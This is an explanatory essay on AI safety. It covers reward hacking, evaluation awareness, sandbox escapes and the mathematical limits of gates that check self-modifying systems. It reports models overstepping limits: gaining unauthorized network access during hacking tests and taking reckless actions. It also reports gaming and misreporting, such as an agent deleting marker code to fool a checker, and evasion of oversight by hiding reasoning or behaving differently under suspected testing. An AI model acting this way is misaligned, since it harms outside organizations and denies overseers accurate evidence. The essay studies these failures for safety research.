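These accounts don't show how often learned systems exploit gaps, because people remember and pass on the surprising cases, and nobody counted the training runs in which nothing odd happened. Twenty-six stories could come from a few hundred runs or from many millions. The collection also cannot include exploits that nobody noticed, so it may make them seem rarer than they are. Dharna and colleagues mostly left out tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, so their cases are better evidence that such behaviour arises unprovoked, but they don't show how common it is.

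The range of settings is still informative because the same kind of behavior appears under different training methods. A similar collection that Joel Lehman and colleagues published in 2020 dealt with artificial evolution, so a reader might have attributed its results to that method. In one of its cases, a six-legged robot flipped onto its back to move without its feet touching the ground. The new collection, which Lehman co-authored, describes a simulated humanoid that learned much the same trick through reinforcement learning. After the researchers removed a rule that ended each trial when the robot fell, it dropped to the ground and slid along on its hips.

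The measured rate of an AI behavior can depend greatly on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during hacking tests. The instructions said that Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. After finding the fourth, it widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe, which lowered the rate to about one in 120 million. Most of the added transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so the model had no comparable opportunity in them.

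The rate is very different when every run offers the opportunity. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs (21%), in ways that affected real people and organizations. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be from about 11% to 35%. A safety case should use a rate measured when the opportunity is present, because a gap matters only when the system can reach it and would gain from using it.

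### A controlled search for loopholes

Laws provide a good test of whether a model can find gaps, because legislators have already found and closed many of them. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) took 32 real sets of rules, such as those on drug patents and airline tickets, and removed the amendments that had closed known loopholes. They then simulated each original system. A language model read the rules and the scoring scheme and wrote a plan, and a second model worked out which actions the plan involved and how many points they would earn. Higher-scoring plans earned more reward in training. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the simulation added a rule against it.

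Although the instructions never asked for loopholes, the model's plans exploited an average of 61.25% of the weaknesses that the real amendments had closed, and about 91% of the plans matched at least one. One plan for cheap air travel matched nine out of ten. In the drug patent simulation, the first new rule matched a 2003 American law, the next ones matched a restriction that the Supreme Court established in 2013, and later ones resembled bills that Congress has not passed.

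Memory may explain some of this success, because the model had probably read about many of these loopholes during its original training. Liu and colleagues therefore also tested it on 20 artificial systems with planted loopholes, and on 20 versions of the same systems set in imaginary worlds. They compared reinforcement learning with three kinds of search that leave the model's weights unchanged, giving each the same number of attempts:

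| Method | Real rules | Artificial rules | Imaginary worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many independent attempts | 53.8% | 44.2% | 60.6% |
| Repeated attempts, with a growing list of new rules | 42.8% | 46.5% | 50.9% |
| Evolutionary search over plans | 53.4% | 52.4% | 59.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.3% | 52.0% | 52.1% |

The imaginary worlds make it unlikely that memory explains the whole result. But the table also weakens the claim that training makes the model dangerous. On real rules, reinforcement learning added only 7.5 percentage points to what the untrained model found by trying many times, and in the imaginary worlds it did worse. The untrained model already had much of the ability, and repeated attempts were enough to bring it out. The simulation also pushed the model towards new loopholes, since a plan that broke one of the added rules earned nothing.

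When Liu and colleagues made penalties up to 20 times as heavy, the model took longer to find its first loophole but eventually found nearly as many. A heavier penalty has no effect on a plan that breaks no written rule. Adding rules did not stop the model either. It was still finding loopholes at the end of five 100-round simulations, and some later plans kept the old trick while following the wording of the rule against it. When the researchers asked the model to check its own plans, it flagged only 37% of the loopholes.

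These results come from simulations and fairly small open models, so they don't predict how often a deployed system would break the spirit of a law. An AI judge decided which plans matched which amendments, although it agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 pairs. Finding loopholes that nobody has yet closed is harder. In *Legal Zero-Days* (2025), six leading models had only limited success with legal puzzles written by experts. That result is more than a year old, however, and *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) reports that a model found an apparently new way to reduce American taxes.

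### Tests that the model recognizes

A steel beam bends by the same amount whether or not an engineer is measuring it, but a language model can notice that the company in its task description sounds invented and infer that it may be in a test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. It does no harm by itself, but if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test, the test reveals less about how it behaves in real use.

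Anthropic's recent models have become much less likely to reach outside a sandbox in tests. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits which files, tools and networks a model can reach, and the company deliberately weakens it for these tests. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2.

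These figures probably come from Siren, a test that gives models routine tasks and places something that would help finish them outside the sandbox. O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) found in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* that recent Claude models still reach outside in a fifth to a third of these cases, but misbehave far less often after doing so than earlier models did.

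In 96% of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings of AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). Pogorelec adds that the model voiced suspicions that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and that Anthropic says this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

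A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model suspects a test in 96% of test runs and misbehaves in 3.1% of all test runs. (These figures come from two different tests, so the result is only an illustration.) The rate of misbehaviour when the model suspects nothing then depends on how much suspicion restrains it:

| Effect of suspicion on misbehaviour | Rate when the model suspects nothing |
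|---|---|
| None | 3.1% |
| Halves it | 6% |
| Cuts it by 90% | 23% |
| Prevents it entirely | 78% |

The overall test result is the same in every row. To tell the rows apart, researchers have to compare runs in which the model suspected a test with runs in which it did not, and only about 40 of 1,000 runs would be of the second kind. If the model behaved well in all 1,000, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.3% on misbehaviour, but the 40 runs alone would give a limit of about 7%.

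The 78% in the last row is a mathematical maximum, and there are reasons to expect the true figure to be much lower. A model that considers whether it is being tested may not conclude that it is. It may also suspect tests during real work, and if it did so as often and for similar reasons, its behaviour in tests would be a fair sample of its behaviour in use. The 96% therefore means little without the corresponding figure for ordinary sessions.

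Some evidence does show that models respond to observation. 凤凰网科技 reports OpenAI's finding that its agents write down noticeably less of their reasoning when they learn they are being monitored. Their actions may not change, but the people checking them have less evidence to examine. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5 had significant rates of evaluation awareness and did not always put it into words, so counting written suspicions of being tested may miss some runs.

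Researchers are trying to make tests harder to distinguish from real use, and AISI built a tool that simulates realistic deployment environments to do this. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would sabotage safety research in simulated scenarios where each model worked as a research assistant at an AI company. They separately measured whether each model could distinguish tests from deployment and how readily it did so. Any safety case that relies on behavioural tests should include this second measurement, because without it nobody can tell which row of the table applies.

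### Whether a trained model is an opponent

The meaning of a 3.1% rate also depends on its cause. If the model occasionally misjudges what it is allowed to do, 3.1% is a failure rate that engineers can try to reduce. But if the model looks for chances to act against its overseers, 3.1% includes only the times they caught it.

Yudkowsky argued for assuming the worst in 2017 essays on "security mindset", a phrase he took from Schneier. An ordinarily cautious designer imagines possible attacks and blocks each one, while someone with a security mindset expects an attacker to think of something else and so looks for a design whose safety rests on a few simple assumptions. Yudkowsky argues that AI needs the second approach because a system more capable than its designers, with even slightly different goals, would have a reason to look for whatever they had overlooked. His argument implies that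 designers should prepare for an active adversary, Wiener's Manichaean devil, even if they have not yet encountered one.

Quintin Pope, a machine learning researcher, disagreed in a 2023 essay. He argued that computer security is unusual among technical fields because clever people are trying to find flaws in the work, whereas training a model normally involves no such adversary. In his view, training forms a model's aims, so a model that plots against its developers would result from training that had already gone wrong. He added that a security mindset would be a terrible way to raise children with good values.

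The StarCraft agents found a gap at the edge of the map without any plan to defeat anyone. Pope is right that an untrained network has no such plan either, but Garrabrant's arithmetic supports the view that search pressure is enough to find gaps. Developers apply that pressure when they train a model to score well, even if the model isn't hostile.

In practice, search differs from hostility because an enemy hides from inspection. The StarCraft agents ran off the map in plain view, and the researchers caught them as soon as they looked. If all optimizers behaved that way, ordinary inspection would catch many of their exploits.

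Search can produce concealment too. In a 2017 experiment that Dharna and colleagues recount, people watched video clips of a simulated robot hand and judged which came closest to grasping an object. Their approval was the reward, and the hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it. The researchers solved the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. Inspection is therefore most reliable when its results don't feed back into training, because training on those results rewards behavior that fools the inspector.

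Today's language models can search for solutions both during training and while working on a task. In one of its hacking tests, AISI accidentally set an impossible task. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service in an attempt to reach AISI's testing systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. The model was pursuing the goal the testers had given it, although a hostile program might have acted the same way.

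Anthropic similarly reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions "in service of a user's goals". Analysis of its internal activity suggests that the model represents these actions as transgressions while carrying them out. If so, they aren't simply mistakes about the rules, and better instructions might not solve the whole problem.

However, instructions do seem to help a lot. O'Rahilly and Kaviani tested simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, and found that they cut the rate at which models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96%. A model determined to escape would have no reason to stop because someone had explained the rules, so the drop suggests that much of the behaviour comes from models trying to finish tasks whose limits are unclear. This evidence is weaker than it would be for a system that could not recognize a test,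 because a model that suspected one might comply only until it ended.

The evidence so far fits the middle view best. Engineers should expect a capable model to find a gap when using it would earn reward or help finish the task, and should analyze the worst case for such gaps. For faults that bring the model no advantage, failure rates remain a reasonable guide. Defenders of the security mindset can argue that a design able to withstand an opponent will also withstand an overeager assistant, but not the reverse. That is a good reason to use such designs where a single failure would be catastrophic. Elsewhere they may be too restrictive, since an agent without access to files or the network can't do much work.

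### Whether good behaviour carries over

Pope's position depends on training that gives a model aims that hold up in new situations. The best recent evidence for this is *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), in which Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic experimented on older Claude models. When they trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Giving advice is quite different from acting under temptation, so the model seems to have learned something more general than a habit. Training on stories about AI systems that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

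Kutasov and colleagues also tried training directly on cases like those in the test. This improved scores on that test but not results on separate audits, so a company that looked only at the test would have thought the problem was solved.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team was less encouraging in December 2026. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible because Kutasov and colleagues report particular methods that worked on particular tests, while Lindsey describes a wider range of efforts, probably including some that nobody wrote up. His summary is the better guide to a training method that nobody has yet tested in unfamiliar situations. The experiments by Kutasov and colleagues show that alignment training can carry over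 to such situations, and that the choice of training material makes a large difference.

The skill of finding loopholes can also carry over. When Liu and colleagues trained a model only on real rules and tested it on the artificial and imaginary ones, its best version found over 15 percentage points more of the planted loopholes than models trained directly on the artificial and imaginary rules. Choosing the best version afterwards inflates that figure, and a small model in a simulation is very different from Claude. Still, the skill might plausibly carry over more easily than restraint, because noticing what a rule fails to cover is useful wherever there are rules, whereas a model may learn restraint only for the kinds of situation in which training rewarded it.

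The same concern applies to the fall from 39% to 3.1%. Anthropic now runs Siren on new models before release, partly to decide which behaviours to address. If it addresses them by training on similar scenarios, the audits by Kutasov and colleagues suggest that behaviour in other situations may improve much less than the Siren score. Developers can check for this by keeping some quite different tests out of training and seeing whether results on those tests improve too.

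## Theorems on verifying a system that changes itself

Like a behavioural test, a proof covers only the version of a system that engineers examined. Suppose they prove that version 1 of a payment program never spends more than $500 a day. If version 1 then writes version 2 and is replaced by it, the theorem is still true of version 1 but doesn't show that version 2 stays within the limit.

The engineers can extend the guarantee by making the spending limit an invariant, which every permitted revision must preserve. In practice, an acceptance gate has to check each revision, so the guarantee depends on the gate's error rate.

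### Errors that add up

If a gate has a 0.1% chance of admitting a bad change at each revision, and its errors are independent, the chance that it admits none in 1,000 revisions is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. It does much better if its error rate falls as the revisions go on:

| Chance of error at revision n | No bad change in 1,000 revisions | In 1,000,000 revisions | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 37% | practically 0 | 0 |
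| 0.1% divided by n | 99.3% | 98.6% | 0 |
| 0.1% divided by n² | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

The risk stays bounded forever only in the bottom row, because only that row's error rates have a finite sum (about 0.16%). The total risk can never exceed that sum, whether or not the errors are independent. The sum in the middle row is infinite, but it grows so slowly that it would take about 10^300 revisions for a bad change to become more likely than not. An infinite sum may therefore be harmless for any system people will run.

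To stay on the bottom row, the gate must err no more than once in a billion by the thousandth revision. By the rule of three, showing this through tests would take three billion independent trials without a failure. This is a strong reason to want a gate that relies on proof. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* explains that the aim is to avoid adding a significant independent risk with each self-modification, rather than to achieve absolute safety. If the gate can fail only when the axioms are wrong, and the chance of that is 1%, the risk is 1% after one revision and still 1% after a million.

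### The Gödel machine

The best-known design of this kind is the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) gives it an ordinary initial learning program, a proof searcher, and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the machine's hardware, its starting code, what its designers know about the environment, and a utility function, which typically adds up expected future rewards and accounts for the resources used in computation.

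The searcher works through pairs of a possible rewrite and a possible proof. It stops when it has proved that making the rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the code alone. The machine then carries out the rewrite, which may replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher.

Leaving the code alone would let the search continue and perhaps find a better rewrite later, so a proof that switching now is better also proves that waiting is not worthwhile. Schmidhuber therefore concludes that each rewrite is globally optimal, given the utility function and consistent axioms.

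A Gödel machine has to ignore every improvement that it cannot prove useful. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, and a real machine would also run out of time and memory. Schmidhuber replies that if a rewrite's usefulness has no proof, humans cannot do much either. This seems to overlook that engineers adopt unproved changes every day because experiments support them. Most progress in machine learning has come this way. A Gödel machine that started from a modern neural network might never find a proof that let it change anything.

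The proofs are also about utility, which is not the same as safety. If the utility function leaves out some harm, the machine may correctly prove that a harmful rewrite raises utility, and then carry it out.

### Trusting a successor

Proving that a rewrite is safe becomes difficult when the new version will itself act on proofs. Consider an agent that takes an action only after proving from a set of axioms, T, that the action is safe. Before handing over to a faster successor that uses the same rule and axioms, it must prove that the handover is safe. The justification looks simple: the successor does only what T proves safe, and whatever T proves is true, so whatever the successor does is safe.

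Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff pointed out in 2013 that the agent cannot prove within T that whatever T proves is true. This difficulty is called the Löbian obstacle, after a theorem the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. By Löb's theorem, if T includes ordinary arithmetic and proves "if T proves S, then S is true" for some statement S, then T also proves S itself.

Suppose T proves "if T proves S, then S is true". If we add the assumption that S is false, the enlarged system proves that T does not prove S. But T fails to prove S exactly when adding "S is false" to T causes no contradiction. The enlarged system therefore proves its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. So adding "S is false" to T leads to a contradiction, which means that T proves S.

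If an agent could prove in advance that everything its successor might prove is true, it could prove every statement, including that dangerous actions are safe. A consistent agent can give this guarantee only for conclusions it can already prove, which defeats the purpose of building a successor that finds new proofs. It can trust a successor with suitably weaker axioms, but then each generation can prove less than the one before, and the first agent in a chain of a thousand successors needs a thousand levels of axioms to give up.

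Simply assuming that successors are trustworthy causes a different problem. For example, an agent might have to press a button eventually, on any day it likes. Each day it reasons that tomorrow's version will make sure the button gets pressed, so it need not do so today. Tomorrow's version reasons the same way, and no version ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, call this the procrastination paradox. They show that, in one model based on formal logic, naive approaches lead either to this paradox or to the Löbian obstacle.

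Later work partly avoids this obstacle. Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that it does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities instead of proofs. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, sketch conditions under which agents that maximize expected utility keep their properties from one version to the next. But with probabilistic trust, errors can again accumulate if each version's small doubt about the next is independent of earlier doubts.

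The obstacle is also less serious for engineers than for the agent, because engineers can keep the proof checker outside the system, as in proof-carrying code. People then vouch for the axioms, and no version of the system has to rely on another version's reasoning. However, the checker and its axioms can't improve along with the system.

### A gate that has to judge every program

Even a gate kept outside the system cannot recognize every improvement. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, treat each version of an agent as a program. The gate is a procedure that compares the current program with a proposed replacement and always stops with a yes or a no. A gate is sound if it accepts only improvements, and complete if it accepts all of them. They prove that no gate can be both sound and complete.

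In the proof, a program scores 1 if, when started on the input 0, it eventually stops and outputs 1. Otherwise it scores 0. The current program outputs 0. The proposed replacement, q, first runs the gate on q itself, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts q and 1 if the gate rejects it.

The gate is wrong whether it accepts or rejects q, because q is an improvement exactly when the gate rejects it. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can contain and use its own complete description, so such a q exists for every gate.

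Moser and colleagues also rule out several ways of avoiding the problem. A gate that only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals still fails, even if it can read the code of the program that generates the list. Randomizing the gate does not help either, because if it gave the right answer at least two thirds of the time in every case, an ordinary program could simulate every sequence of coin flips and take the majority answer. Hiding the gate's code makes q harder to write, but q still exists, and a proposer can learn a good deal from the gate's past decisions.

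The theorem is close to one that Henry Rice proved in 1953. Rice's theorem states that if a question about what programs compute has different answers for different programs, no procedure can answer it correctly for every program. Moser and colleagues acknowledge the connection and describe their main contribution as the model of a gated self-improvement loop.

Rejecting q gives up almost nothing, because q is an improvement only if the gate rejects it. A gate that rejected everything it could not analyze would still be sound. However, q resembles a realistic failure. In practice, accepting a program means deploying it, so a model that can tell when it is being evaluated could behave well before acceptance and badly afterwards, without running the gate's code.

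Both guarantees hold again if the score has a time limit. Suppose a program must answer within T steps and the gate considers a fixed number of proposals. The gate can then run each proposal for T steps and choose one that scores higher than the current program. The construction with q no longer works because the gate itself takes more than T steps, so a program that runs the gate inside itself runs out of time and scores 0.

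But the gate now protects only the timed score, and the true score can fall while the timed one rises. Moser and colleagues construct a sequence of programs in which this happens at every step. In an example with 100 tasks, the original program solves all of them correctly but too slowly, so its timed score is 0. Each update makes the program fast on one task and wrong on another. After 50 updates, the timed score has risen to 50, and the number of tasks the program solves at any speed has fallen from 100 to 50.

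Nothing in this example tries to deceive the gate. A longer time limit would reveal the loss at once, so Moser and colleagues recommend a short limit for routine checks and an occasional check with a longer one. They do not establish how fast the true score could fall if the system adapted to that schedule.

### Predicting whether safety will last

A gate that compares two finished programs can run only after the system has written the new one. It would be more useful to know beforehand whether a change will preserve safety, but *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) proves that no algorithm can predict this in general.

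He represents self-modification as a fixed rule that turns each program into its successor, and makes three assumptions about it. What the successor computes depends only on what the current program computes, not on how its code is written. A program that never produces any output counts as unsafe, and its successor is unsafe too. At least one safe program has an unsafe successor. Under these assumptions, no algorithm can determine for every program whether the rule preserves its status as safe or unsafe. This follows from Rice's theorem, because whether a program keeps its status depends only on what it computes, and some programs keep their status while others don't.

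Gumbau Mezquita's theorem does not support his conclusion that algorithms can certify lasting safety only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing, which he equates with narrow AI. Suppose a program is "safe" if it gives an answer to every input, and the rule for revising it adds 1 to each answer. The program then computes something new after every revision, but if it answers every input at the start, it always will. The theorem does not apply to this rule because the rule never turns a safe program into an unsafe one, and a safety engineer would try to find rules like it.

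The conclusion fails even where the theorem applies. In one of the paper's own examples, "safe" again means answering every input, and the rule deletes every answer except the one for input 0. Anyone who knows that a program is safe can therefore predict that its successor will not be. The hard part is finding out whether the program is safe to begin with, which no algorithm can do for all programs. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem no longer applies if the system may choose only from a small, fixed set of harmless transformations.

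He also argues that using one AI to supervise another leads to an endless regress, because each supervisor would need its own supervisor. But his proof assumes that every supervisor modifies itself, which a simple proof checker doesn't have to do.

His warning about testing is more convincing. Suppose testers try inputs 0 to t on version t. Every version could then pass all its tests and still answer wrongly on every other input. The same problem affects any check of a finite number of outputs, but a proof about the code avoids it.

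### Classifiers and verifiers

Many practical gates are classifiers that measure some features of a proposed change and accept it if it looks like changes that turned out to be safe. They don't run every case or check a proof. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* analyzes these classifiers over a long series of revisions and sets two requirements. The chances of accepting a bad change must have a finite sum, so that the risk stays bounded. The chances of accepting a good change must have an infinite sum, since otherwise the system will almost certainly stop improving at some point.

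The main theorem is that no classifier can meet both requirements if safe and unsafe changes overlap in the measured features and the chance of accepting an unsafe change falls as a power of n, such as 1/n². Overlap here means that any combination of features found among safe changes also occurs among unsafe ones. To accept very few unsafe changes, the classifier must accept only a narrow range of features, which excludes most safe changes too. If δ is the chance of accepting an unsafe change, the chance of accepting a safe one is at most Cδ^β, where C and β depend on how the two groups differ and β is less than 1. When δ falls as 1/n², this limit falls as 1/n^(2β). The theorem assumes enough overlap for β to be above one half, so the limits on accepting safe changes have a finite sum.

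The proof does not cover error rates that fall just fast enough to have a finite sum, such as 1/(n ln² n), so a classifier with such rates might meet both requirements. The proof also assumes that the mix of proposed changes stays the same over time, which is unlikely if the system learns which changes the gate accepts.

For a fixed number of revisions, the paper gives an exact limit. Suppose that safe and unsafe changes have normally distributed scores with the same standard deviation, and that their averages are Δ standard deviations apart. The best possible classifier accepts a good change with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(δ) + Δ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With a total risk budget of 1 spread evenly over all revisions, the formula gives these results:

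| Separation Δ | Good changes accepted, 1,000 revisions (δ = 0.1%) | Good changes accepted, 1,000,000 revisions (δ = 0.0001%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.14% | 0.00016% |
| 1 | 1.8% | 0.009% |
| 3 | 46% | 4% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 89% |

At a separation of 1, the classifier would accept about 87 out of a million good changes. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* compares this with a verifier that accepts half of them, or 500,000. But the bottom row shows that a classifier with very good features could outperform that verifier even over a million revisions. The paper reports separations of only 0.06 to 0.09 in three physical systems. If those values are typical, classifiers are nearly useless for long runs of self-modification, mainly because their features are uninformative.

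The verifier in the paper uses a margin of safety. For example, engineers might thoroughly check one robot controller and find that the robot always stays at least 20 centimetres from any obstacle. They also prove that changing the controller's parameters by one unit shifts the robot's path by at most 5 centimetres. Any controller less than four units from the original is therefore safe, so a verifier that accepts only controllers within that distance never accepts an unsafe change.

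This verifier succeeds because it measures distance. Every change within four units is safe, so safe and unsafe changes no longer overlap completely, and a classifier that used the same distance as a feature would do equally well. The guarantee also keeps every version close to the original design. Even after a million changes, the system would not be very different, and engineers would have to verify a new starting point before it could go further. The 500,000 changes are safe, but they may not improve anything.

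An experiment in the paper applied the method to GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, by varying 147,456 of its adjustable numbers. All 50 random changes tested within the permitted distance were safe, but "safe" meant only that the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its starting value. The limit on how fast perplexity could change was estimated from samples, with a safety factor of five, rather than proven. At 95% confidence, 50 random successes are compatible with up to 6% of such changes being unsafe, and they are even weaker evidence about changes that an optimizer would choose.

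### When a model outgrows its data

Self-modification can also damage a system's ability to learn. For example, a program might separate two kinds of points on a line by fitting a polynomial, and raise the polynomial's degree whenever this improves the fit. Given 20 points, it can eventually reach degree 19, where it can fit any labels, even ones assigned by coin flips. Each change looked like an improvement, but the perfect fit is no evidence that the program will classify new points correctly.

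The usual measure of this flexibility is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that a family of models can label in every possible way. For polynomials of degree 19, it is 20. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, prove that a self-modifying learner keeps its general learning guarantee if and only if the VC dimension of everything it could turn into stays bounded. Under this guarantee, enough data will bring the learner's error close to the lowest its models can achieve, whatever the source of the data.

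The proof combines all the models the system could ever reach into one family and applies the classical theory to it. Checking each version separately isn't enough, because many simple families can together form a very flexible one. A system that modifies itself to raise its immediate utility can therefore stop meeting the conditions that make its utility measurements meaningful.

Wang and colleagues propose a gate that accepts a new model only if it meets two conditions. The model must belong to a family that the engineers chose in advance, with a limit on its VC dimension. Its error on a separate validation set must also be lower than the old model's by at least 2ε + τ, where ε is the largest likely gap between measured and true error for any model in the family. The old model's error may look ε too high and the new one's ε too low, so a measured improvement of 2ε could come entirely from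 measurement error. Requiring a further τ ensures that the true error falls by at least τ.

Because ε covers every model in the family at once, the gate's chance of failure does not grow with the number of revisions, which solves the problem of accumulated error. But the system can accept only a limited number of changes. If its error starts at 20%, the lowest possible error is 5% and τ is 1%, the limit is 15. The guarantee also requires independent data from a source that never changes, which is the stationarity assumption.

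Large models would need an enormous amount of data to keep this guarantee. Apart from constants, ε is about the square root of the ratio of the VC dimension to the number of validation examples. With a VC dimension of 100, getting ε down to one percentage point takes about a million examples. A neural network with a billion weights has a VC dimension of roughly a billion or more, so it would need at least ten trillion examples. In practice such networks learn well from much less data than this. The guarantee covers the worst possible source of data, so a system can lose it and still be able to learn.

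In their later paper on safety, Wang and colleagues argue that the same concern applies to human correction. If a system's capacity grows much faster than the supply of corrections, the system can treat each correction as a special case and leave its behaviour elsewhere unchanged. They suggest regularly testing whether a batch of corrections still has a general effect, and reserving some of the system's capacity for learning from future corrections.

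### Restricting what can change

Rice's theorem applies to procedures that must judge every possible program, but engineers can restrict which programs a system may write. No procedure can tell for every program whether it will stop. But a program always stops if it has no recursion and each of its loops repeats a fixed number of times, and a computer can easily check for both conditions. Restricting a system to such programs makes it somewhat less flexible but lets a gate guarantee that every program it writes will stop.

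Another option is to leave the program unrestricted and limit its effects. Suppose a self-modifying program heats and cools the chemical tank from the earlier example, and a fixed valve keeps the program's contribution to the disturbance between −0.5 and 0.5. The tank stays within one degree of its target as long as the total disturbance is below 1. If all other sources contribute less than 0.5, the proof covers every program the system could write, without anyone having to analyze them. Gumbau Mezquita describes this kind of shielding as a sacrifice, because the system loses some actions it could otherwise take. The sacrifice is small for a tank, but the method works only for harms that must pass through something like a valve, which misleading advice does not.

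A gate that accepts any program with a valid proof of improvement allows much more freedom, and it is sound if its axioms are sound. Moser and colleagues show that every such gate misses infinitely many genuine improvements. This is because a computer could list every program the gate accepts by generating all possible proofs in turn, but no computer can list all genuine improvements. To do so, it would have to confirm for each one that the old program never outputs 1, even if that program runs forever.

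A system can miss infinitely many improvements and still accept infinitely many others, so the theorem does not show that progress would stop. In practice, progress depends on how many useful changes come with a proof. AI can already prove many ordinary programs correct, but for changes to a large neural network's weights, such proofs are available only for narrow properties.

All these guarantees assume that the system cannot alter the gate. Wang and colleagues call this assumption gate integrity, and note that an agent may have reason to weaken a gate that blocks changes it would gain from. They suggest making the gate unchangeable, enforcing it from outside, or requiring every change to the gate to preserve the same limit on capacity. Under the last option, the rule about changing the gate also needs protection, a problem they do not claim to have solved. An unchangeable gate avoids that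 problem, but any gap in it is permanent, and each more capable version of the system has another chance to find it.

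## Trials of systems that revise themselves after a check

Researchers now run systems that revise themselves, test the result and continue from there, so they can study part of the question about acceptance gates by experiment. Most of these systems change the harness rather than the model's weights. The harness is the software around the model, including its prompts, stored memories, tools and the code that decides when to use them. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (Jiang, 2026) distinguishes these systems from those that change the weights, usually in separate training runs, and from those that do both.

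A model with fixed weights can behave very differently when its harness changes. In *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026), the small model GPT-5.4-nano scored about 30% on a spreadsheet benchmark at first and 78% after an optimizer revised its harness and instructions. The stronger GPT-5.5 scored 37% before any revision. A safety case that covered only the weights would not have accounted for GPT-5.4-nano's improvement.

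A system that revises itself changes the rules that govern its behaviour, so the assumption that those rules stay fixed (stationarity) fails. But Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, note that many current systems carry changes forward without necessarily altering the procedure that proposes and selects them. Where that procedure stays fixed, engineers can examine it once and rely on the result.

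A few systems also revise the procedure they use to change themselves. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* describes HyperAgents, in which the agent that writes the changes can also edit itself. On a simulated task of designing rewards for a four-legged robot, the system reached a median score of 0.372, compared with 0.213 when researchers kept that agent fixed. This is only modest evidence that letting the agent edit itself can improve results, because there were just five runs of each kind.

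### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the Gödel machine's proofs with tests. Their system starts with one coding agent, built from a frozen language model and tools for running commands and editing files. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code to produce a new agent. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. The agents cannot change the rules for choosing parents or maintaining the archive.

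After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, up from 20% for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark covering several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Picking the highest-scoring of many agents exaggerates the gain, but much of it was real, because the agent that evolved on SWE-bench also solved 28.9% of Polyglot, which was not used to select it.

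Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents. A gate that admitted only improvements would have rejected both, and the search might never have reached the final design. Strict gates therefore have a practical drawback, in addition to the mathematically proven limits on acceptance gates.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop the language model from sometimes making up the results of a tool it had never run. The harness put special markers in the log whenever a tool really ran. A checking function then searched the model's own text for those markers, which would show that the model was imitating a tool. One agent got a perfect score after only two modifications by removing the code that wrote the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. The model could still invent results, but the function could no longer detect them.

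The researchers had hidden the checking function from the agents, and they report that this kind of cheating was more frequent when the function was not hidden. But the function relied on markers written by code that the agents could edit. Hiding or locking the checking function is therefore not enough if the system being checked controls the evidence that the function uses.

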